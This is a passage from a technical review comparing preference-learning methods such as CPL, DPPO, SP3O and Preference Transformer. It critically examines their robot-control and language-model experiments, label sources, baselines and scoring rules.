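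Offline studies of segment length are hard to compare with this one. Hejna and colleagues varied the length for CPL on the drawer task while holding the data at 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. Doubling the length then also doubles the number of recorded actions CPL learns from, so the experiment measures how much longer clips help for a fixed number of comparisons, not for a fixed number of steps watched. Knox and colleagues suspected that longer segments make it harder to tell which step deserves the credit but show more varied combinations of events. They found no significant relation between length and performance in small grid worlds with noise-free regret preferences. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that segments of 25 and 200 steps worked about equally well in most tests on a simulated walker, perhaps because a gait repeats and a short clip shows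 most of it.

Human raters also limit how short segments can usefully be, because they need time to understand even a very short one. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest segments for which judging time still grew roughly in line with length. The bound assumes that people judge ten 5-step segments as quickly as one 50-step segment, which is probably wrong.

### Tests on simulated robots

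Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with online DPO, P3O and the zeroth-order method on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Every policy started from random parameters and received 100 updates, each using 10 new trajectories. SP3O compared segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, while the other methods compared whole trajectories. The researchers varied the time horizon, which is the number of steps in a trajectory, and repeated each setting with 100 seeds. The table shows how the final average reward per step changed as the horizon grew.

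| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Flat | Fell |
| HalfCheetah | Flat | Fell | Flat | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

For every robot, at least one of the three SP3O versions beat all the other methods at the longest horizon, though taking the best of three versions favours SP3O somewhat. The zeroth-order method was unlikely to do well in this test, because it tries at most 100 directions in 100 updates and the policy network has more than 4,000 parameters. The researchers left out robots whose episodes often end early, so the results do not cover tasks where a fall cuts the trajectory short.

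The experiments matched the amount of feedback by the number of steps shown to the rater. Online DPO and P3O compared 45 pairs of trajectories per update, and SP3O compared enough pairs of segments to cover the same number of steps. At a horizon of 1,000, that is 900 pairs of 50-step segments or 9,000 pairs of 5-step segments, so SP3O received between 20 and 200 times as many answers as online DPO. Doubling the horizon doubles SP3O's number of answers, while online DPO still gets 45. The extra answers are a real benefit if people's effort depends on how much they watch. If it depends on how many decisions they make, SP3O's growing advantage on long tasks could simply come from having more feedback.

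No people took part in these tests, and the 50 simulated votes for each pair depended heavily on the robot's later rewards. In an endless task with a steady reward and a γ of 0.99, the steps before the last action account for only 4 per cent of a 5-step segment's score and 39 per cent of a 50-step segment's. A human rater would have to predict the rest from a very short clip.

With 20-step segments and a horizon of 1,000, one training run uses about 11 million votes, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons to train a reward model on other simulated robotics tasks. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get. They suggest using AI judges or a learned preference predictor, but acknowledge that a predictor could bring back some of the problems of a reward model. Their baselines included neither a reward-model method nor CPL, so the tests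 can't show whether SP3O outperforms either, even with unlimited votes.

### Making a language model less toxic

The other experiment trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to continue provocative prompts without toxic language. At each step, the model generated two continuations for each of eight prompts. Online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations of the same prompt. SP3O split the continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, including across prompts. Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, scored the texts, and one text was preferred over the other if its toxicity score was at least 0.05 lower.

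Across five seeds with continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O reached lower toxicity than online DPO for the same divergence from the original model, but did about as well as P3O. With limits of 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer steps, while the other two methods slowed down. All three kept a similar balance between toxicity and divergence, so the benefit of longer continuations was speed. Here too, longer texts gave SP3O more pairs per step.

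This version of SP3O differs a good deal from the one in the theorem. D was always +1 or −1, which avoids infinite values but trains the model to win more comparisons rather than to lower its average toxicity as much as possible. The classifier scored each sentence without an estimate of what would follow. The current model wrote the text, but the ratios compared that model with the original GPT-J because this gave better results for all the methods. The experiment is therefore evidence that comparing sentences can speed up training when a classifier provides labels automatically, but only weak evidence for SP3O's account of how people judge segments.

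## Tests on simulated manipulation with computed preference labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL, which the SP3O experiments left out, against two reward-model methods and two kinds of behaviour cloning on six Meta-World tasks: moving an object between bins, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole. A computer, rather than people, labelled each pair of clips according to regret, so the results show how well CPL works when its assumption that people judge by regret is roughly right.

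### Recordings from a half-trained arm

For each task, the researchers trained a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning until it succeeded about half the time, then recorded 2,500 episodes of 250 steps. The actual success rates ranged from 16 per cent for pressing the button to 60 per cent for opening the drawer. They also added random noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The noise probably helps any preference method, because it makes the arm take better and worse actions in similar positions.

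They cut 64-step segments at random from these recordings and built two kinds of dataset. The sparse dataset has 20,000 segments, each used in only one of its 10,000 comparisons. Those segments contain 1.28 million steps, about twice as many as the recordings, so they overlap heavily, and a step from a rejected segment often appears in a preferred one too. The dense dataset has only 2,500 segments, which cover at most a quarter of the recordings, but it compares every segment with every other, for a total of about 3.1 million comparisons.

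People could not give 3.1 million answers, but the dense comparisons amount to a ranking of 2,500 segments, which an efficient sorting procedure could produce from about 25,000 answers. This would work only if the answers never contradicted each other, which is true of computed labels but not of human ones.

The researchers also changed Meta-World to show the policy the goal position, which the standard version hides, and to vary the arm's starting position. They considered these changes necessary for good regret labels, but the changes make the success rates hard to compare with those from other Meta-World studies.

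### Labels from an expert's value estimates

To calculate regret, the researchers needed to know how well an expert would do from any state. Their expert was the always-successful policy mentioned earlier, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm. A segment's score is the reward it earned, plus the discounted value of the state it ends in, minus the value of the state it starts in.

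A segment can be preferred under this score even if it earns much less reward. Suppose γ is 0.99, so a value 64 steps ahead is multiplied by 0.526. One segment starts in a state with value 500, earns 200 and ends in a state with value 540, for a score of −16. Another starts in a state with value 300, earns 60 and ends in a state with value 450, for a score of −3. The second segment is labelled as preferred, although the first would be if the labels were based on partial return.

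Different estimates of regret often produced different labels. On the four tasks that Hejna and colleagues checked, their chosen method agreed with each of three alternatives on 59 to 74 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50 per cent. Some of the alternatives agreed with each other less often than that. Labels based on α log π, the quantity in CPL's own loss, matched the chosen method's labels on 61 to 74 per cent of pairs. The labels used in the tests are therefore only a rough version of the ones CPL's theory describes.

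### What the baselines control for

One baseline, supervised fine-tuning, clones all the segments and then only the preferred ones. CPL also starts by cloning all the segments, so the comparison shows whether learning from the rejected segments improves on imitating the preferred ones. The baseline's filter is weak with both dense and sparse comparisons, because in a quarter of random pairs both segments come from the worse half of the data, and fine-tuning still imitates the better one. A stricter baseline would have cloned only the top-ranked segments, which the dense labels identify.

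The other cloning baseline imitates the top 5 or 10 per cent of whole episodes, ranked by the true reward. CPL has no access to this reward, so a higher score for CPL cannot come merely from finding and copying the best episodes.

The researchers tested the usual approach of learning a reward model first with P-IQL, which assumes that people judge segments by partial return. They used Hejna and Sadigh's carefully tuned version.

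The researchers also trained a policy with PPO, using a learned reward and a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. PPO collected another 3.84 million steps, or about 15,000 episodes, by acting in the simulator. Including the original segments, it had 25 times as much data as CPL in the dense setting and four times as much in the sparse one. They therefore call the comparison unfair.

### Success rates from state measurements

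The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that receive the simulator's state measurements. It includes fine-tuning on preferred segments only for the dense data, because that method's sparse results were within one point of its dense results on every task.

| Task | Recorded episodes | Cloning best 10% | Fine-tuning, dense | P-IQL, dense | CPL, dense | P-IQL, sparse | CPL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
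| Bin picking | 55.6 | 62.6 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| Button press | 15.6 | 18.9 | 21.6 | 16.2 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 29.8 |
| Door opening | 54.0 | 57.5 | 63.3 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| Drawer opening | 60.1 | 61.5 | 62.6 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Plate sliding | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.6 | 49.6 | 61.1 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Sweeping | 42.3 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Average | 43.6 | 48.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

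The clearest result is that CPL beat fine-tuning on preferred segments on every task, by an average of 15 points with dense comparisons and 17 with sparse ones. P-IQL also beat fine-tuning on every task except button pressing. Rejected segments therefore contain useful information, whether a method uses them to train a reward model or a policy.

Cloning the best episodes improved on the recordings by only about five points on average, and keeping only the best 5 per cent gave much the same result. An episode may have earned a high reward because the arm started in an easy position, in which case copying it would help little with difficult positions. Hejna and colleagues' conclusion that CPL improves on the best behaviour in the dataset is too strong, because the best recorded episodes presumably succeeded, while CPL's policy still fails in a third of its attempts on average. The experiment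 shows that CPL learns a better policy than cloning those episodes does.

The quality of the recordings still seems to limit CPL. On the button task, where 16 per cent of the recorded episodes succeeded, its best success rate was only about 30 per cent.

PPO averaged 60 per cent with both dense and sparse comparisons, above P-IQL in the dense setting and below it in the sparse one. The researchers found PPO very sensitive to the weight of its penalty. They also had to keep the standard deviation of its actions at 0.5 or more, which is a lot of noise for actions between −1 and 1. The results are therefore stronger evidence that PPO was hard to tune here than that fresh data helped little.

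### Two claims about five of six tasks

Hejna and colleagues claim in their introduction that CPL beats the reinforcement learning baselines on five of the six tasks when comparisons are denser. In the results section, however, they claim that it beats "prior methods" on five tasks when comparisons are sparser.

The introduction's claim fits the state results. With dense comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL on all six tasks and PPO on all but bin picking, where PPO reached 83.7 per cent. The claim about sparse comparisons is true only against P-IQL and the cloning baselines, and CPL led P-IQL by just 0.9 points on plate sliding. PPO beat CPL on door opening and plate sliding, so CPL had the highest score on only four tasks.

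Hejna and colleagues' October 2023 version had no PPO results, so the sentence about sparse comparisons was correct when they wrote it. They kept the sentence after adding PPO. Leaving PPO out of the count is defensible because it used extra data, but the sentence doesn't mention that exception.

### Why denser comparisons widened the gap

CPL's average lead over P-IQL was 4.8 points with sparse comparisons and 10.4 with dense ones. The gap was wider with dense comparisons because P-IQL's average was 6.9 points lower than with sparse ones, while CPL's was 1.3 points lower. The researchers suggest that CPL benefits more from many comparisons per segment because its contrastive loss gets more informative pairs. A later revision by Hejna and colleagues describes CPL as performing "even better" on the dense data, but it did better on three tasks and worse on the other three.

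The two datasets differ in the number of segments and comparisons, so these averages can't separate the two effects. CPL got nearly the same result from an eighth as many segments, which suggests that extra comparisons can make up for narrower coverage. CPL also improved with more comparisons in the separate test described earlier, which used a fixed set of 5,000 segments.

A simpler explanation for P-IQL's poor results with dense data is that its reward model may have been undertrained. The researchers tuned all the methods on 10,000 comparisons and list the same 50,000 reward-model updates for both datasets. With 96 comparisons per update, that is 480 passes through the sparse data but only about one and a half through the dense data. The reward model also fitted the labels poorly when the researchers increased the number of comparisons in the 5,000-segment test. Training it for longer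 might have recovered some of the lost performance. As the researchers argue, having to retune another network is a disadvantage of using a reward model, but that is different from learning a worse policy when properly tuned.

### Camera images and computing costs

The researchers repeated the tests with 64-by-64-pixel images instead of state measurements. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks.

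| Input and comparisons | Fine-tuning on preferred | P-IQL | CPL | Tasks where CPL beat P-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 6 |
| State, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 | 5 |
| Images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 5 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 2 |

With images and sparse comparisons, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally. CPL did better at pressing the button and sliding the plate, and P-IQL did better at opening the door. On the other three tasks, P-IQL led by 1.5 points or less. With dense comparisons, CPL scored higher on five tasks, but its lead on sweeping was 0.6 points, which the researchers call a tie.

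P-IQL did better with images than with state measurements, even though images contain no more information about the task. CPL did about two points worse with images. Hejna and colleagues attribute P-IQL's improvement to data augmentation. During training they shifted each image by a few pixels at random, which made the learned values more reliable, and they had no equivalent for state measurements. If they are right, much of CPL's lead on state data comes from P-IQL's networks overfitting, and better regularisation might narrow the gap without changing the reward-model approach.

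CPL was cheaper to train. The figures below are for 200,000 training steps on images, using one Titan RTX graphics card.

| | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| CPL | 2.1 million | 10.2 hours |
| P-IQL | 9.6 million | 16.5 hours |

P-IQL has more parameters because it trains a reward model and two value networks as well as a policy. The robot needs only the policy once training ends, so CPL doesn't reduce computation when the robot is acting. Part of the difference in training time may be avoidable, because the researchers gave P-IQL batches as large as CPL's, about 6,100 images per update. CPL has to process whole segments, but implicit Q-learning can train on smaller batches of single steps. The researchers expect CPL's advantage to grow with larger networks. The number of hours saved would grow, but the ratio of training times depends mainly on how many networks each method trains.

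With camera images and 10,000 comparisons, the two methods succeed about equally often, so the main reason to prefer CPL is that it needs less computation.

### Whether the labels favour CPL

Labels based on regret match CPL's assumption and contradict P-IQL's, which seems to favor CPL unfairly. Hejna and colleagues argue that these labels should also help P-IQL, because the reward P-IQL learns from them approximates the optimal advantage. Using that advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged and can make learning easier.

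The reply is correct if the learned reward fits the labels perfectly, but P-IQL's learned reward is only an approximation. P-IQL also looks further ahead than these labels require. With a perfect advantage function, looking one step ahead is enough to choose the best action, yet the P-IQL baseline used a discount factor of 0.99 and so added up estimated rewards over roughly a hundred steps, which lets errors in the learned reward accumulate. A better test of the reply would set P-IQL's discount factor to 0, so that it treats the learned rewards as advantages.

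A more direct check would be to label the same segments by partial return and train both methods again. The study has no such run, so it can't show how much of CPL's lead depends on the labels. Labelling rules also differ between studies, and a method's ranking may depend on the rule as well as on the method. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares 25-step Meta-World segments by their total true reward and treats a pair as equal if the totals differ by no more than 12.5. *PAWS* (2026) takes its labels from the log-probabilities of the best available policy, which is even closer to CPL's own score.

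CPL did well with noisy labels, even though different estimates of regret often disagreed, which partly addresses the objection. But the disagreements may have mostly involved segments of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm. Human answers could differ from regret more systematically, for instance by favouring any segment in which the gripper is near the handle.

The regret labels and the selection of the best episodes also depend on the true reward, which is an imperfect measure of success. A policy can therefore learn exactly the behavior the labels favor and still fail at the task. In Meta-World experiments by Cho and colleagues, their method earned the highest return on the door-opening task but had a relatively low success rate.

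### Peak scores and a rerun

The reported success rates are the highest points of averaged learning curves. Hejna and colleagues tested each state-based policy on 25 episodes after every 5,000 training steps, averaged the results over eight neighbouring tests and then over random seeds, and took the maximum. They used four seeds for state-based policies and three for image-based ones.

They chose this method because CPL can overfit if training goes on too long, while P-IQL tends to stabilise, so scoring only the final policies would penalise CPL. Taking each run's best score would be too optimistic. Their compromise still assumes that someone can stop training at the right moment. Finding that moment took 2,500 test episodes per run on state data, as many episodes as the whole recorded dataset contains. Someone training a real robot offline could not do this, so the scores probably overstate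 what CPL would achieve in practice, perhaps by more than they overstate P-IQL's results.

Small differences in the tables mean little. Each state result comes from 800 test episodes, so the standard error is about 1.7 points at a success rate of 60 per cent. That excludes variation between training runs, which can be much larger. For door opening with sparse comparisons, the reported spread was 9.3 points for CPL and 6.6 for P-IQL, while their averages differed by 1.1.

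Cho and colleagues used the code and datasets released by Hejna and colleagues, with four seeds, for the rerun of CPL mentioned earlier. Most success rates were close to the originals. The main exception was plate sliding, where success fell from 61 to 45 per cent with dense comparisons and from 56 to 41 per cent with sparse ones. Success at bin picking with sparse comparisons fell from 83 to 69 per cent, with a spread of 21 points.

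Using the rerun's figures, CPL still beats the published P-IQL results on five of six tasks with dense comparisons, by an average of 8 points. With sparse comparisons, it wins on only three tasks, and its average is about a point below P-IQL's. Cho and colleagues did not rerun P-IQL on these datasets, and its scores might have changed too. CPL's lead over fine-tuning on preferred segments holds up better. In the rerun, CPL still scores higher on every task except plate sliding with sparse comparisons, where the two are within a point.

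## Tests on locomotion and hand control with human preference labels

In the Meta-World tests, a computer labelled the clips using a formula that matched CPL's assumption about human judgement. The DPPO and CPL papers also report tests on D4RL recordings that people had labelled. The papers share four of these datasets, two of a one-legged hopping robot and two of a two-legged walking robot. Both use the reward-model method Preference Transformer (PT) as a baseline, usually with implicit Q-learning (IQL). DPPO and CPL score almost the same on the shared datasets, but DPPO beats PT by a wide margin in the DPPO paper, while CPL falls slightly short of PT in the CPL paper.

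### Labels from the researchers themselves

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled the hopping and walking clips themselves because they thought people who knew the robots would give cleaner answers than crowd workers. For each comparison, they watched two random clips from the recordings, each 100 steps (three seconds) long, and could call them equal. They made 500 comparisons for each "medium-replay" dataset, which contains recordings of a partly trained policy as it learned, and 100 for each "medium-expert" dataset, half of which comes from an expert.

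They report that the medium-expert labels took one to two hours and the medium-replay labels at most ten minutes. Ten minutes for 500 comparisons is only 1.2 seconds per pair of three-second clips, so the two times may be swapped.

The labellers' written rules said that both robots should move as far to the right as possible without wasting energy. However, labellers were to mark down a hopper that landed unsteadily, or a walker that was about to fall or walked abnormally, for instance on one leg, even if it had travelled farther. Distance decided the comparison only when the clips were about equal in these respects. Distance travelled is close to partial return, but marking down a robot that is about to fall requires considering what would happen after the clip ends, which regret also takes into account. The rules therefore don't fully match either preference model.

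An and colleagues used these labels for DPPO, but kept only 100 of the 500 comparisons for the walker's medium-replay data because they found that fewer were enough. They also used 100 released comparisons for each of two datasets in which a robotic hand handles a pen. They labelled four further datasets themselves:

- For HalfCheetah, a running robot, they made 500 medium-replay and 100 medium-expert comparisons. Here distance came first and a stable posture broke ties, the reverse of the order for the hopper and walker.
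- For two kitchen datasets, they made 100 comparisons each. The robot arm that had completed more of the required jobs in the right order won, and wasted effort on irrelevant jobs, such as turning on a burner, counted against it in a tie.

All the scores below measure the benchmark's own reward, on D4RL's usual scale. This reward may not match what the labellers wanted. The walker's reward, for example, covers speed, energy use and staying upright, so a policy gets no direct credit for walking on both legs.

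### DPPO against Preference Transformer

The table gives DPPO's and PT's mean scores over five training runs, with standard deviations. The last column gives the score of IQL when it receives the true reward.

| Dataset | PT | DPPO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 42.3 ± 0.5 | 40.8 ± 0.4 | 44.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 59.7 ± 25.8 | 73.2 ± 4.7 | 100.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 43.3 ± 39.8 | 50.9 ± 5.1 | 74.8 |
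| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 83.6 ± 3.8 | 92.6 ± 0.7 | 85.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 67.8 ± 32.3 | 107.2 ± 5.2 | 84.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.8 ± 0.4 | 108.6 ± 0.1 | 107.5 |
| **Locomotion average** | 67.8 | 78.8 | 82.7 |
| Pen, human | 53.0 ± 31.7 | 76.3 ± 14.4 | 53.8 |
| Pen, cloned | 42.9 ± 24.4 | 75.1 ± 7.7 | 51.3 |
| **Pen average** | 48.0 | 75.7 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 48.0 ± 11.9 | 52.5 ± 3.1 | 50.6 |
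| Kitchen, partial | 40.2 ± 12.3 | 49.4 ± 5.7 | 58.8 |
| **Kitchen average** | 44.1 | 51.0 | 54.7 |

DPPO has a higher mean than PT on eight of the ten datasets. PT leads by about a point on the other two, HalfCheetah's medium-replay data and the walker's medium-expert data. On the walker's medium-replay data, PT combined with CQL instead of IQL scored 52.8, slightly higher than DPPO, but that combination did much worse overall.

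Nearly 60 per cent of DPPO's total lead on locomotion comes from the hopper's medium-expert data. The lead is also less certain than the averages suggest, because PT's results varied so much between runs. On the walker's medium-replay data, two runs scoring 0 and three scoring 72 would produce almost exactly the reported mean and spread, so PT may have learned to walk in some runs and failed completely in others.

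DPPO's scores varied less than PT's on all ten datasets, an advantage for anyone who can do only one training run. An and colleagues also varied the number of labels for the two hopper datasets, and DPPO's average score was higher than PT's at every number tested. With 200 labels on the medium-replay data, PT's hopper learned to stand still. The labelling rules may have contributed, since a reward model that learned the preference for steadiness but not the one for distance would reward standing still.

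Part of DPPO's lead may come from dropout rather than from how it uses preferences. Its policy network used a dropout rate of 0.25, so training switched off a random quarter of the units at each step to limit overfitting. PT's policy used no dropout on the locomotion tasks and a rate of 0.1 on the others. Hejna and colleagues found that dropout helped every method in their Meta-World tests, so more dropout might have helped PT here too.

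An and colleagues left out AntMaze, a set of navigation tasks on which PT had averaged 49 and a plain reward model 20, because they had found a bug. The goal differs between recorded episodes, but the test environment always uses the same one. When they corrected the environment, IQL's average with the true reward fell from 61 to 7. The bug is a good reason to exclude the tasks, but doing so also removes the ones on which PT had improved most over earlier reward models.

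### The pen, the kitchen and cloning

DPPO's best result is on the pen tasks, where it leads by 28 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. But IQL averaged only 52.6 with the true reward, against 48.0 with PT's learned one, so a perfect reward model would have closed only a small part of the gap. The problem seems to lie in the reinforcement learning stage. An and colleagues suggest that value learning works poorly here because the hand has 24 action dimensions, compared with 3 to 9 in the other tasks. The result is therefore stronger evidence for avoiding value learning on such tasks than for avoiding reward models.

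Behaviour cloning also avoids value learning, so it is an important comparison. An appendix to the DPPO paper gives results for cloning the best 10 per cent of trajectories, apparently ranked by PT's learned reward, and for RvS, which trains a policy to imitate recorded behaviour given a target return or goal.

| Task | Cloning best 10% | RvS | PT | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 19.4 | −1.8 | 53.0 | 76.3 |
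| Pen, cloned | 37.4 | −2.2 | 42.9 | 75.1 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 40.9 | 27.5 | 48.0 | 52.5 |
| Kitchen, partial | 53.4 | 26.0 | 40.2 | 49.4 |

An and colleagues write that DPPO beats both cloning methods on all four tasks, but cloning scored four points higher on the partial kitchen data. The standard deviation for cloning was 9.0, so that difference could easily be chance. Over both kitchen datasets, DPPO averaged 51.0 and cloning 47.2, so copying trajectories picked by a learned reward worked almost as well as DPPO.

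On the pen tasks, cloning the best tenth may be a poor baseline. The recordings include human demonstrations, and if most of them are good, discarding nine tenths loses useful examples. The obvious controls would be to clone every recording, or only the segments that DPPO's predictor labels as preferred. The appendix includes neither control, and it has no cloning results for locomotion.

Those controls would be especially informative on medium-expert data. If the predictor always ranks an expert's clip above one from the partly trained policy, three quarters of the preferred clips in random pairs would come from the expert. Cloning those clips might be enough to produce a good policy, so DPPO's high scores on these datasets don't show how much it gains from moving away from the rejected clips.

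### CPL with DPPO's predictor

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on the four hopper and walker datasets. Because they had only 100 or 500 human comparisons, they used DPPO's preference predictor, with all its settings unchanged, to label many more pairs from the recordings, and trained CPL on those. They started from DPPO's code, and their main changes were CPL's loss, with α set to 0.2, and a policy that outputs probabilities.

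The experiment therefore tests CPL together with a learned predictor and does not show how CPL would perform with the human labels alone. It also does not independently confirm DPPO's results, because a flaw in the predictor would affect both methods. The two methods' scores differ by at most 2.6 points on any of the four datasets, which is unsurprising because their losses are nearly the same and both learn from the same kind of predicted labels.

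CPL outscored PT on the hopper's medium-expert data, 109.1 to 86.7. PT led by a wider margin on the walker's medium-replay data, 76.6 to 48.3, and by 6.5 points on the hopper's medium-replay data. The two scored about the same on the remaining dataset.

Hejna and colleagues also ran P-IQL, the plain reward-model baseline, which averaged 80 on the four datasets. They used Hejna and Sadigh's implementation but removed its data augmentation so that no method would have it. With augmentation, P-IQL had averaged 88 in Hejna and Sadigh's own tests, higher than CPL's 85. Removing augmentation makes the comparison of losses fairer, but someone choosing a method for a robot would keep it.

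### Three sets of scores for one baseline

The next table lists the PT scores from all three papers beside those of the direct methods. The averages are over the four shared datasets.

| Dataset | PT, original | PT, rerun for DPPO | PT, rerun for CPL | DPPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 84.5 | 59.7 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 72.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 69.0 | 67.8 | 86.7 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
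| Walker, medium-replay | 71.3 | 43.3 | 76.6 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 110.1 | 109.8 | 110.2 | 108.6 | 109.2 |
| Average | 83.7 | 70.2 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 84.8 |

Whether the direct methods beat PT on average depends on which paper's PT scores are used. DPPO leads PT by 15 points using the score from the DPPO paper, leads by one point using the score from the original PT paper, and trails by three using the score from the CPL paper. CPL's margins are almost identical.

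Both groups reran PT rather than copying the original scores, and both used the code that Kim and colleagues released, so the differences must come from the data, the settings, the scoring or chance.

The data differ most clearly in the number of labels for the walker's medium-replay recordings. An and colleagues gave PT 100 comparisons, while the other two papers used 500. This dataset accounts for almost half of the gap between the two reruns. DPPO had the same 100 labels, so the comparison within the DPPO paper is fair, but it is weak evidence of how PT performs with the full set.

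The scoring rules also differ. Hejna and colleagues reported the peak of each averaged learning curve, as they did on Meta-World. This raises every method's score and probably helps an erratic method like PT more than a steady one like CPL. An and colleagues trained for a million steps and describe a plain average over ten test episodes for each of five runs. Kim and colleagues also used ten test episodes per run, with eight runs. CPL's average of 84.8 was therefore computed under a more lenient rule than DPPO's 85.0.

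Some of the 13.5-point gap between PT's four-dataset averages in the DPPO paper and the original comes from the missing labels, and chance could account for much of the rest. Judging by the reported spreads, the standard error of the average is about 6 points in the DPPO paper and 3 in the original, so the gap is nearly twice the standard error of the difference.

The problem more likely arose in learning the reward or passing it to IQL than from a badly configured IQL. With the true reward, IQL averaged 92 on these four datasets in the DPPO paper, compared with 84 in the original. Kim and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to keep IQL stable, but An and colleagues do not mention doing so in their rerun.

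Some results hold whichever PT scores one uses. On the hopper's medium-expert data, both direct methods beat every version of PT by at least 20 points. On the walker's medium-expert data, every version of PT leads by less than two points. On the walker's medium-replay data, both direct methods trail PT by more than 20 points when PT has all 500 labels. The ranking does depend on the PT scores for the hopper's medium-replay data, where the direct methods beat one rerun but lose to the other and to the original.

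### Why the walker data went badly

Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did poorly on the walker's medium-replay data because the labels there do not follow regret. They learned from Kim and colleagues that one person labelled the clips using rules planned in advance.

The rules differ from regret in a way that could matter. Suppose one clip starts with the walker already at full speed and another with it standing still. The first walker will usually cover more ground, even if it slows down and the second accelerates as well as it can. If both look stable, the distance rule favours the first clip, although the second has lower regret. A reward model can represent this preference by rewarding speed, but CPL and DPPO can only make the actions in the first clip more likely, including the ones that slowed the robot down. The same problem arises when people simply like clips in which the gripper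 is near the drawer handle.

However, the hopper's labels followed almost the same rules, and so did those for the walker's medium-expert data, where CPL matched PT. The explanation could still hold if starting positions matter less in those datasets. In medium-expert data, for example, most ways of judging would rank an expert's clips above the others. But Hejna and colleagues did not measure how well regret fits any of the four sets of labels, so their explanation remains a guess.

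The predictor could also be causing the low scores, since DPPO did about as badly as CPL on this dataset. A lack of labels seems an unlikely cause, because CPL scored no higher with its reported 500 comparisons than DPPO did with 100. Training PT's reward model on the predictor's labels would help separate the possible causes. If PT's score also dropped to around 50, the predicted labels would be the cause. If it stayed near 75, the cause would be how the direct methods turn labels into a policy.

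### The same tests with computed labels

An and colleagues repeated their comparison with labels from a script that always picks the segment with the higher total reward, or partial return. DPPO still had the best average, so its lead over the baselines does not depend on labels that follow regret. DPPO and PT with IQL had results similar to those with human labels, while PT with CQL did much worse.

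Kim and colleagues had run a similar check on their own reward models. On the four hopper and walker datasets, a plain reward model and PT both averaged 80 with computed labels, but with human labels the plain model averaged only 62 and PT averaged 84. With computed labels alone, PT's more elaborate model of human judgement would have appeared to bring no benefit on these tasks, even though it led by 21 points with human ones.

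They also found that the script's labels often differed from the human labeller's. In one pair of walker clips, the script's label did not account for a fall because the script added up only the reward inside the clip. They concluded that tests with computed labels can be misleading.

### A small trial on a language model

The DPPO paper's last experiment is the language-model comparison with PPO described earlier. Both methods used the same predictor, which has 350 million parameters and was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. DPPO raised the predictor's average score for responses by 1.37 points, and PPO raised it by 1.19. DPPO's model also stayed slightly closer to the original, with a divergence of 0.0083 against 0.0091 for PPO's.

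Both methods train towards the predictor's judgements, so a model might score highly only because it has learned to exploit the predictor's errors. An and colleagues therefore also used human judges. For each of 300 prompts per method, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the more helpful of two responses, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the original, and the majority decided. DPPO's win rate was 69.7 per cent, only three points above PPO's, which is less than the standard error of the difference (nearly four points).

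The workers did not compare DPPO's responses with PPO's directly, which would have been a more sensitive test. They also judged only helpfulness, although the predictor was also trained on harmlessness judgements. The trial has no DPO baseline, so it does not show whether DPPO's predictor is worth adding, since DPO can train on the same human comparisons without one.

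## Results when other authors test the methods

Most of the scores for CPL, DPPO and IPL so far come from the groups that developed them. An exception is the rerun by Cho and colleagues, in which CPL averaged below both P-IQL and cloning on their new recordings. Other groups have also run the three methods as baselines for their own new methods. These tests have the opposite bias, because researchers have much more reason to tune their own method than the baselines. Comparisons between two baselines are more trustworthy, since a group presenting a third method gains little if CPL loses to P-IQL.

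### Weighting whole segments

*PAWS* introduces preference learning with advantage-weighted segments to address the problem of dividing credit among steps. Suppose a network gives a two-step segment a total advantage of 1. Step scores of 0.5 and 0.5 would fit the comparisons as well as scores of 3 and −2, because training constrains only their sum. Many methods nevertheless use the step scores individually. If a policy clones each action with a weight of exp(score), the first split gives both actions a weight of 1.65. The second gives them weights of 20 and 0.14, so the policy copies one action and almost ignores the other, without any basis in the data.

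PAWS also trains a network A(s,a) on the comparisons, using the regret preference model, but it only uses the network's total for a whole segment. That total sets one weight for all the actions in the segment, and the policy clones them with that weight:

$$w(\sigma)=\exp\big(A(\sigma)/\eta\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{\sigma}w(\sigma)\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

This weight comes from maximising the average advantage while limiting the divergence from the recorded segments. A larger η makes the cloning less selective. For three segments with total advantages of 2, 1 and 0, the effective number of segments, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 2.0 with η = 1. With η = 10 it is 2.98, which is almost the same as cloning all three equally. The developers set η by choosing a target for this effective number, which was 10 per cent of the segments on Meta-World and 30 per cent on locomotion tasks.

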